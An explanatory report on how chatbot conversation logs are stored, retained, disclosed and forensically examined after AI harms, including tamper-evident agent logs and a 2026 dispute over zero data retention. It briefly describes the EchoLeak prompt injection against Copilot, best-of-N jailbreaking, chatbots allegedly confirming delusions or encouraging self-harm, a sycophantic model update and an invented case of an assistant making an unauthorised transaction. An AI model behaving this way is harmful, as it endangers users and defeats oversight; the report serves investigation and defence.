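# Chatbot conversation logs as evidence: how retention and disclosure rules shape investigations of AI harms

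## What a conversation log is and who wants to see it

A conversation log is the stored record of a user's messages to an AI chatbot and the chatbot's replies, with attached data such as the time of each message and the version of the model (the trained program that generates the replies). The large chatbot services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, create these logs by default. Most logs interest only the user, but when someone dies by suicide, attacks another person or loses money after using a chatbot, the log is usually the best evidence of what the system did, and the company that may be at fault usually holds it. How much anyone can find out depends on how long the company keeps logs, when the law forbids it to delete them, and who outside the company is allowed to have them.

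### What the company stores

A message typed into a chatbot travels to a data centre, where servers run the model and send back a reply. The company keeps the text of that exchange along with other data about the user. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company collects prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from any outside services the user has connected. It also collects the date and time of each request, the internet address, the general location, the type of device, the features a person uses and any feedback they give on a reply. Account information includes a name, contact details, a date of birth and payment information. Lawyers divide this material into content, meaning what the user and the system wrote, and non-content data, meaning facts about the account such as the name, payment details and times of use.

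Companies also produce records about conversations. OpenAI runs software that scans chats for signs of dangerous behaviour and passes some of them to human reviewers, as Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a Washington Post investigation. A safety flag is the mark such software puts on a conversation. It can matter as much to an investigator as the text, because it is evidence of what the company could have known and when.

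### Where the copies lie

A chatbot conversation can be stored both in the user's chat history and on the company's servers, so an empty chat history is poor evidence that no record remains. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, but the server copy may remain for up to 30 more days, or longer if security or legal obligations require it. A temporary chat, which the service does not save to the user's history, can also remain on the servers for up to 30 days. A file saved separately remains after the user deletes the chat in which they worked on it.

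Investigators can also search the user's own phone or computer, and they often try this first. According to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, many of the transcripts that have surfaced in US court cases came from searches of users' devices. Often the device just gives access to the account, as when an officer scrolls through the chat history in an unlocked app. Some apps also leave text on the device itself. Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) examined six AI companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner and have more than 25 million combined downloads, and found that sensitive user information often stayed on the device.

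Deleting the app may not remove every trace of a conversation. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write an email in the name of an invented bank, then deleted the application and found the email still in the computer's working memory. They tested only one computer and had not restarted it, so the result supports seizing a computer quickly but gives little reason to expect the same result a month later.

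Some people run a model entirely on their own computer, so no chatbot company has a copy of their conversations. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, recovered readable prompt histories from files left behind by the software used to run such models.

The fourth possible holder is a business that has built its product on another company's model. Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews children's media, describes Snapchat's chatbot My AI as running on OpenAI's technology. As of 2024, Snapchat's owner, Snap, kept both sides of My AI conversations until the user deleted them. A conversation with Snapchat's AI was key evidence in a 2024 murder trial in Virginia, ABC17 News reports. The model's supplier may also hold a record. OpenAI tells developers that by default it keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved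 business customers can arrange zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, though some features are excluded. Investigators may therefore miss a copy if they ask only the app's owner, or find that none was kept if they ask only the model's supplier.

On workplace accounts, the employer's administrators may also be able to read what staff type. A few services leave no server copy for anyone to request. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) gives two examples. Apple handles what it can on the user's device and says it uses data sent to its servers only to answer the request. Meta has begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" designed to work in a similar way.

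### Which harms people investigate

Investigations of AI harms include cases of suicide or self-harm, violence, and delusion. After a suicide or an act of self-harm, investigators examine whether the chatbot encouraged the person or steered them towards help. This is an issue in the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. In cases of violence, a user may have planned or rehearsed an attack in conversation. The person accused of killing two people at Florida State University had discussed a mass shooting with ChatGPT. Delusion cases concern users who came to hold false beliefs that the chatbot's replies seemed to confirm. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot confirmed his false beliefs.

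The fourth group is damage done by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that altered the system until the computer no longer worked. The harm comes from commands the agent ran, so the words are only part of the record. Anthropic now warns users in its privacy policy, quoted by PPC Land, that some outputs may send messages, change files or interact with other companies' services.

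### Who asks for logs, and why

People who want to see a log rarely want the same thing from it.

| Who asks | What they want to know |
|---|---|
| Users | What did I write, what did the system reply, and what does the company still hold? |
| Families | What was happening in the last weeks, and did the chatbot make it worse? |
| Litigants (the parties to a lawsuit) | Does the log help to prove or defeat a claim, whether against the AI company or someone else? |
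| Police and prosecutors | Who did this, what did they intend, and is anyone still in danger? |
| Coroners (officials who inquire into sudden or unexplained deaths) | Who died, and when, where and how? |
| Regulators | Did the company break a rule, and will the same fault harm others? |
| Researchers | How common is this behaviour, and what causes it? |
| Journalists | What happened, and does the company's account of it hold up? |

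Police may need only a few lines of a conversation log. In Springfield, Missouri, officers investigating damage to 17 cars searched a student's phone with his consent and found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. The model version made no difference to that case, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares official forms for reporting AI incidents and finds that the European Commission asks for the exact product and software version, what went wrong, and the likely cause.

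The parties also differ in how many logs they need and whether those logs must identify people. A family needs the log of one identified person. A researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot endorses a delusion needs thousands of logs, including ordinary ones for comparison, and can usually do without names. Journalists mostly work from logs that others have already obtained. Waldvogel and De Vynck searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. They treat this count as incomplete because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect.

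In the cases those two reporters describe at length, the log served as evidence of what the user had done, planned or tried to hide. Investigators looking into the chatbot itself have to examine the company's conduct, and for that they need material that a phone search will seldom turn up, such as safety flags and records of changes to the model.

### Five steps from event to explanation

Whether anyone can reconstruct what happened depends on five steps: recording, retention, preservation, disclosure and interpretation.

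Recording means capturing the relevant facts at the time. If the company never stored the model version, or the web page an agent was reading when it went wrong, a court order cannot recover that information. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's activity log may consist of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a website's data terms in an earlier session.

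Retention is how long a company keeps a log in the ordinary course of business. A useful record can disappear without anyone intending to hide anything, because a deletion schedule applies regardless of what a conversation contained.

Preservation means keeping a log that the company would otherwise delete, because a court, a regulator or an expected lawsuit requires it. A demand to preserve a log has to arrive before the company deletes it. Suppose a student who used only temporary chats dies, and the parents first hear of the chats from a friend six weeks later. By then OpenAI would ordinarily have deleted its copy, unless it had a safety or legal reason to keep it, so a lawyer's letter demanding preservation would arrive too late.

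Disclosure means giving a log to someone outside the company. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues observe that the public notices leave out the details needed to establish how and why the assistant followed the instructions. Without activity logs, outsiders cannot judge for themselves whether the fix addressed the cause.

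Interpreting a log means establishing what the user understood, why the system replied as it did, and whether the reply changed anything. Even with full access, this can be difficult. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had its own records and the model itself. A family faces a harder problem because no log shows what would have happened without the chatbot.

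A log can help a coroner only if the company recorded it and kept it, and the coroner can obtain it and interpret it correctly. A misread log may be worse than no log, because the wrong explanation then seems to have documentary support. Each copy goes through these steps separately, so a screenshot or an unlocked phone can still provide evidence after the server copy is gone, though such copies survive by luck and tend to be partial. The company decides in advance what to record and how long to keep it, usually before anyone outside knows that there is something to investigate.

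### The conflict between evidence and privacy

Logs are useful to investigators because people are candid with chatbots, which is also why having a log exposed hurts. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that with a full exchange, "There's no guessing at what your thought process is".

A teenager identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, arguing that their apps had caused him years of addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put them into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money. His own lawyer says the logs had no bearing on how the case ended. If so, he lost his privacy without any benefit to the court. The disclosure also put his father in the public record, though his father had written none of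 the messages.

But deleting conversations can also harm people. Parents who believe a chatbot talked their child towards suicide cannot test that belief without the conversation, and neither can a company that believes it was wrongly accused. Later users are also harmed if a fault goes unexplained and the company doesn't fix it.

Companies have their own reasons both to delete logs and to keep them. Deleting logs protects users but also removes evidence that might count against the company. Keeping them helps investigators and also provides material for training models and, at some companies, for advertising. When the New York Times demanded user conversations in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the company objected that the demand conflicted with its privacy standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI deserve legal protection like that given to conversations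 with a doctor or lawyer. US courts have only begun to consider the matter. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) covers two rulings from February 2026, one refusing to shield a criminal defendant's AI documents from prosecutors and the other protecting the ChatGPT queries of a person representing themselves in a civil case.

The conflict is hard to settle partly because companies cannot tell in advance which conversations will matter. A teenager may use the same temporary chat setting because a subject is embarrassing or because they are planning to die. Safety flags allow a company to keep the conversations that look dangerous and delete the rest, but automated detection misses some dangerous ones. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents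 were service faults, so the figure is only a hint of how many dangerous conversations a flag would miss.

De-identification removes names and other details so that a log can no longer readily be tied to a person. This helps researchers but does little for a family looking for one particular person's log, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from de-identified data. As a compromise for agents, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited initial period, extending it if an investigation needs more time, and setting a longer period from the start where an agent handles something risky, such as a user's financial decisions. This would still mean storing many private records for the few that an investigation needs, and the logs would already be gone for any case that comes to light after the period ends.

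## What a log must contain for an investigator to reconstruct events

A conversation transcript shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, but often not why the chatbot replied as it did. Before each reply, the company's software assembles an input for the model, known as the context window, from the user's latest message, earlier messages and anything else the company has chosen to add, much of which the user never sees. To explain a reply, an investigator needs to know what that input contained, which model received it and what other software did with the model's output.

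### The parts of a complete record

A log must above all contain the messages and replies, including those the user discarded. *VCT*, a proposal for verifiable chat records (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), notes that users edit earlier prompts, regenerate replies and delete messages, so a conversation branches. A user may have regenerated a reply five times before getting the one they acted on, and a screenshot of the last attempt would not show the earlier ones.

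The time of each message lets an investigator connect the conversation to events outside it. A reply that arrived ten minutes before someone's death raises different questions from one that arrived a month before. Times also help the investigator work out which instructions and model were in use.

The instructions a chatbot receives usually include a system prompt, which is text from the developer that the software adds to every conversation. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user's transcript would have contained the strange replies but not the change that caused them.

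A log must record the exact model version because companies change models without renaming them. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more flattering to users. With the exact version and a record of changes, an investigator can check whether a behaviour began with an update.

Many chatbots also keep notes about the user, called memory, that they can use in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. In 96% of cases they found no request from the user to remember anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and would have missed requests phrased in other ways. About half the entries contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. A reply that seems unrelated to the current conversation may therefore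 be based on a note from a different one.

The model's input may also have included web pages, emails or files that the software retrieved. Investigators need copies of these as they were at the time, because a page can change and an attacker can hide instructions in it. If the system could act as well as write, investigators also need its tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software.

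In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own machine and can send email, control a browser and run commands. They gave it tasks on a test computer and compared the disk before and after each one. OpenClaw stored every tool call as a request with its exact parameters, paired with a result that included the output, the time and an error flag. This is a good record of tool calls because an investigator can use the pair to separate what the agent tried to do from what happened.

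Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply. This reasoning can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat on a task, but Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw could store only what the model's supplier sent back. For current Claude and Gemini models, the supplier sent summaries and an encrypted version of the rest. Even complete reasoning is weak evidence of why a model acted as it did, because it often leaves out cues that shaped the answer.

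Safety flags can come from several layers of software. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen messages and replies in real time, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of stored logs. A complete record would include the result and time of each check, which employees read the conversation, and what they decided. Without the record of employee review, an investigator cannot tell whether the company's software missed a danger or its employees saw it and did nothing.

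Some of the most useful evidence is outside the log. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces AI systems leave, recommend starting with policies, test results, audits and version histories, which investigators already know how to read. When they compared their catalogue with the US National Transportation Safety Board's file on a crash involving an Uber self-driving test car, they found that 26 of the 30 AI-related items in the file were documents of this kind. A chatbot company's files will differ from a car developer's, but an investigator who asks only for the log is likely to miss a lot of evidence there too.

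### What a user can export

A user can obtain some of this record without a lawyer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. In the ChatGPT copies that Dash and colleagues used, each message came with its time, the model used and a link to the message before it. The copies also included the user's ratings of replies and the entries that created memories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on copies from 300 users, also lists profile details and uploaded or generated files.

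Neither description mentions system prompts, safety flags or staff notes, but both give examples rather than a full inventory, so OpenAI may still include them. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* lists only "chat history and other relevant account data". An export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Users in Business and Enterprise workspaces cannot export from the settings menu.

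The fuller record can mislead too, because it contains things the user never saw. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as final to the user and keeps the reasoning and tool details in its own files. An investigator who wants to know what influenced a user has to distinguish what the system produced from what the user saw.

### What developers should keep and share

Ezell and colleagues propose different rules for what a developer should put in an incident report, keep in its own files, and show to investigators who ask.

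The report would name the exact model and system version, link to public documentation, and describe the tools the agent could use. It would also give any non-sensitive settings needed to rerun the system. Because logs contain private information, the report would include only redacted logs or harmless excerpts.

Ezell and colleagues want the developer to keep complete inputs and outputs from every component, including the filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. Each entry would include the time, location, anonymised user and session identifiers, and component version. For tools, the developer would also record how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

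Investigators could then request fuller logs, training documentation and the record of changes to the system. In severe cases they could examine the model itself, running the same version in the same software environment as in the incident, either at the developer's offices or through a special connection.

Ezell and colleagues concede that, without regulation, these recommendations depend on companies adopting them voluntarily. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but Sidhu and colleagues found no standard set of monitoring and reporting requirements across the field. Ezell and colleagues also accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention, and they suggest that developers restrict who qualifies for it.

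### How access changes the conclusion

Even a complete log is useful only to investigators who can access it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training data and training process. Grey-box access covers the system around the model, including logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

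In one invented case, a financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant can look up documents and customer histories and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks on the transactions. Over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be corrupted training examples, a planted document, hidden instructions in an input, a model update or a weakness in the checks on transactions.

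| Investigator | Evidence it can reach | What it concludes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider (white-box) | Weights, training settings and the data used to adapt the model | Corrupted training examples probably caused the steering | High |
| The advice firm (grey-box) | Prompts, customer histories, stored documents, tool calls and policy-check logs | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
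| A regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The assistant behaved harmfully in a consistent way, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

The firm can rule out some explanations but cannot inspect the model. The regulator has to experiment on a substitute built to imitate the original, because the provider has already updated the original by the time the regulator investigates.

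Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the confidence levels as part of a hypothetical scenario, so the levels illustrate the argument but don't test it. They also measure an investigator's access to evidence but not the investigator's independence. The provider has the best evidence, but it may also be the party at fault, and outsiders would struggle to repeat its analysis. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and do not prove a cause. A family with an exported chat is in much the same position as the regulator.

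### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, an approach known as the order of volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems, starting with what vanishes soonest:

1. the working memory of the chips that run the model;
2. the assembled context window;
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit;
4. the memory of the host computer and the software running the agent;
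5. logs of requests and replies;
6. the store of documents the system can search;
7. saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory;
8. the model's weights;
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

The items at the top of the list usually survive only if someone arranged to capture them before anything went wrong. Those at the bottom last, but the provider usually keeps them. The person harmed therefore has trouble obtaining either kind.

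Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw never stored the assembled context and deleted its runtime logs after 24 hours. The transcripts lasted much longer. When a user deleted a session, the software only renamed the file and removed it from the index, so the conversation stayed on the disk.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

An investigator can test a disputed reply by sending the model the same conversation again, but a harmless answer does not show that the disputed reply was forged or that the model was safe.

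The same prompt can produce different responses, partly because of random sampling. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, and a number called the seed determines the sequence of random choices, so investigators want a record of both.

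Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a particular conversation one time in 20. An investigator who replays the conversation 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing that reply. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 replays. Both figures assume that the investigator has the right model and the complete context.

Gruber and Hilgert kept every setting they could constant, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. They attribute the variation to sampling, small differences in the assembled context, and changing responses from outside services. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, so investigators can rely on those more than on the text the model wrote.

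The original model may also be unavailable, because a provider can retire it, or update it without telling anyone, between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a reply to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents used to produce it. They consider this a capability the field still lacks.

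A replay can show that a model is capable of a certain kind of reply, which may be enough for a regulator deciding whether a product is safe, but investigators need the original record to establish what the model told a particular person on a particular night. Even then, Staeves and colleagues conclude that existing methods can establish what an AI system did, but that new methods are needed to tie its actions to a particular user's input.

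### Chain of custody and linked hashes

A record is useful in a dispute only if the other side can check that nobody has altered it. Investigators keep a chain of custody, a written history of who held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. When they receive a file, they compute its hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so anyone can later confirm that the file hasn't changed since the investigator received it.

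This protects a log only after it leaves the company. Xing and colleagues note that people can forge screenshots and edit exported text, and that shared links often lead to pages the company can still change. They write that in cases such as the Raine family's suit against OpenAI, confidence in the records rests on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody tampered with the company's logs.

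A tamper-evident log deals with the earlier period by making later changes visible. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built one for AI agents, with a name borrowed from aviation. Each entry has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed;
- the policy checks on it;
- any human approval;
- the command that ran;
- its effects;
- the sources the agent had consulted;
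- the versions of the code;
- any other agent that had delegated the task.

They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, on the grounds that it varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues want the reasoning kept.

Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 1 records that an agent proposed deleting a database, entry 2 records that no human approved it, and entry 3 records that the command ran. If someone later changes entry 2 to "approved", its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 3. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite entry 3 and every entry after it.

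A company that controls the whole log could rewrite it. To make such changes detectable, *Agent Flight Recorder* groups entries into batches and combines their hashes, pair by pair, into a single hash for the batch, *M*. It then calculates *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), where H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and *R*ₜ₋₁ is the result for the previous batch. The system publishes each *R* on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. No one can learn anything about the contents from the 32-byte published value, but a rewritten log would no longer match it.

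Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Linked hashes alone detected every reordering, but only nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. They missed changes to the final entry because no later entry was linked to it. Adding batches made those changes detectable. Only publication exposed a "fork", in which the operator keeps two internally consistent histories and shows them to different people. There were no false alarms, and the full system typically added about 48 millionths of a second per entry.

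The perfect scores mostly confirm that the mathematics works as designed. The tampering tests used synthetic activity. The study used its only real agent records, 38 events from coding tasks, to measure speed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues list six limits:

- The recorder never sees an action that bypasses it.
- Once an attacker controls the machine, new entries may be false.
- If the stored contents are lost, the hashes cannot bring them back.
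- The recorder does not capture the model's internal workings or agents' communication through other channels.
- If the blockchain is unavailable, recent entries go unprotected until it returns.
- An operator can delay publication on purpose.

For investigations of AI companies, the most serious problem is that some events may never be logged. A log can pass every check even if the company never records its safety flags.

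Who vouches for the log also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log run entirely by the operator still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Remedies include a blockchain or an independent timestamping service. For chatbots, Xing and colleagues propose that the user's device and the company's server both sign a hash covering all the user's conversations, so that neither can later present a different history without the other. They have built only a prototype.

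### Deleting the words and keeping the proof

Cryptographic erasure lets a company erase a private conversation even from a log that exposes every deletion. The company encrypts the text, stores it apart from the chain of hashes, and destroys the decryption key when the text is due for deletion. Nobody can then read the text, but the chain remains intact. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, clears the encrypted contents of entries past their retention period and adds a record of the erasure to the chain.

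Giving each log entry its own key can also limit what an investigator sees. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, an operator can release the keys to three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest closed. But the software derives those keys from one key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could open every entry. Destroying the key to a single entry also does not make that entry permanently unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again.

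Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether cryptographic erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. After erasure, investigators could prove that an entry existed and that nobody had altered its hash, but they could not read what the chatbot had written.

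## How long AI companies keep conversations

A company can hand over a conversation only while it still has a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic keep saved chats until the user deletes them, then erase their own copies within 30 days. Both make exceptions, and whether an investigator finds anything often depends on those exceptions.

### Personal accounts

Ordinary ChatGPT conversations have no expiry date, whether or not the user archives them. After a user deletes a chat, a copy may remain on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days, but support staff will not restore it. A relative who deletes a chat by mistake would therefore need a legal demand quickly to save that copy. The 30-day deadline doesn't apply if OpenAI must keep the chat for security or legal reasons, or if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user's account.

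OpenAI keeps a copy of each temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, but does not train models on these chats. The user can let a temporary chat draw on existing memories, which are notes ChatGPT keeps about that person, but the chat creates no new ones. If the user sends data to another company's service during the chat, that company may keep it for longer than 30 days.

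OpenAI says that even when a user has turned memory off, ChatGPT may draw on limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Investigators should therefore ask for any safety information the system had about the user, as well as the chats.

Anthropic follows the same basic rule for Claude. When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from their history immediately, and Anthropic deletes it from its storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?* Anthropic keeps chats longer if it uses them for training, if users have rated them or if they break its rules.

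In 2025, Anthropic gave people on its personal plans until 8 October to choose whether it could train models on their chats. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* extended retention to five years for those who agreed and kept the 30-day period for those who refused. Anthropic now says that it holds the five-year copies in de-identified form. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic will not train future models on it, though the text stays in any training run already under way. This policy on deleted chats does not specify when Anthropic will delete the de-identified copy.

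Anthropic also keeps feedback for five years. A user who presses the thumbs-down button under a reply may unknowingly cause the company to keep data about that exchange long after the rest of the conversation has been deleted.

When Anthropic's software flags a chat as breaking the company's usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores the software gave it for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, Anthropic could still show for several years that the chat had been flagged as harmful, but nobody could check whether the software was right. The two-year period applies only to chats flagged as breaking the rules. A chatbot could encourage a user's delusion for many weeks without the user breaking any rule, and the software might flag nothing.

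Both companies can keep chats for longer in some cases. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal requirements, disputes and violations of its policy. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read chats to investigate abuse, help a user, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. OpenAI also logs every time someone reads a user's content, so after a death the log could help show whether anyone at the company had read the conversation.

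| Type of record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days after deletion | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Temporary chat (Anthropic calls it "incognito") | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts, unless flagged |
| Chat used for training | No 30-day deadline once de-identified | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
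| Flagged chat | As long as security or legal obligations require | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 for the scores |
| Requests from other companies' software | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days by default |

Google keeps temporary chats with its Gemini chatbot for up to 72 hours, according to a summary of companies' terms by AICollab Nexus. If that is right, a family that learned of such a chat a week after a death would be too late to obtain it.

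### Business accounts and other companies' apps

Employers often control how long their staff's chats are kept. According to OpenAI's training material, ChatGPT's business plans keep chats until the user deletes them, but the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a shorter period of at least 90 days. Administrators can also view, export and delete their staff's conversations, according to wording recorded by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. An employer in a dispute with an employee may therefore be able to delete evidence that the employee would want.

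Enterprise customers can also collect conversations through a compliance system built for audits. It includes temporary chats, which administrators can obtain for 30 days even if the workspace has a different retention period. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for only 30 days and tells customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. A worker's temporary chat may be lost unless the employer set up that download before anything went wrong.

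An app built on another company's model sends each request through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software use another's. OpenAI keeps two kinds of data about this traffic. Its 30-day logs for detecting abuse may include the results of safety classifiers, and OpenAI can keep them for longer if the law or the need to protect someone from harm requires it. It also stores whatever a particular feature needs in order to work, and those periods vary widely:

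- OpenAI keeps a conversation that the developer has stored with it until the developer deletes it.
- By default, it keeps a reply from its main interface for at least 30 days.
- A reply generated in the background can stay on disk for only about ten minutes.
- Audio replies last for an hour.
- When an app uses OpenAI only to turn speech into text, OpenAI keeps neither the recording nor the transcript.

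Two apps built on the same model can thus leave very different evidence, and an investigator needs to know which features the developer used.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar 30-day limit for API traffic. Anthropic may keep the data longer if the customer uses a storage feature, the two companies have agreed on a different period, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its policy or comply with the law. It keeps flagged chats and feedback for the same periods as on personal accounts.

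### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Under zero data retention, an AI company does not keep even the 30-day copy. This appeals to banks, hospitals and law firms, whose prompts may contain other people's confidential information. In 2026, Anthropic and its customers disagreed publicly about the practice because Anthropic had concluded that it could not safely offer its strongest models with zero data retention.

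On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with a new condition that organisations using them let it keep prompts and responses for 30 days. This applied even to organisations that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Software that checks each request and then discards it would not connect these requests. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be just as hard to recognise from a single request.

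The rule changed nothing for personal accounts, whose chats Anthropic already stored. For the businesses it did affect, Anthropic promised that by default none of its employees could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one only through a controlled process, for example after software had flagged it. A log they could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its software had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

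Where the copy was stored depended on how the customer reached the model. If a business used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored data stayed with Amazon or Google. A business that used Anthropic's own platform could turn retention on for one workspace and off for others. An investigator would therefore have to find out which service and workspace a request had used before asking for a copy.

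PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that on 10 June Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined Anthropic's new data retention terms. The restriction applied to the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, where staff could still use the other Claude models under zero data retention, according to The Free Press Journal.

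Regulated businesses disliked having outsiders hold their data, and they also had practical objections. A bank that lets a new supplier store sensitive information has to tell its customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms must also follow rules on who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not qualify. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes these complaints and says most customers understood the security argument, but many still found the models difficult to use.

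Anthropic held its position for most of the summer. In an August risk report, it predicted the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI accepted Anthropic's main argument, that checking requests one at a time misses serious threats, but it did not do the same. On 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

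The two companies disagreed about who should store the conversations. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that prompts and responses stay on the customer's own systems, where automated software examines them. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how severe it is. The customer can then share the conversation, for instance to appeal a penalty. The main exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because US law requires it to report them.

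In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then store the customer's content in encrypted form, which people may not review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. A customer's contract at the time of an incident is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI kept than the public announcement.

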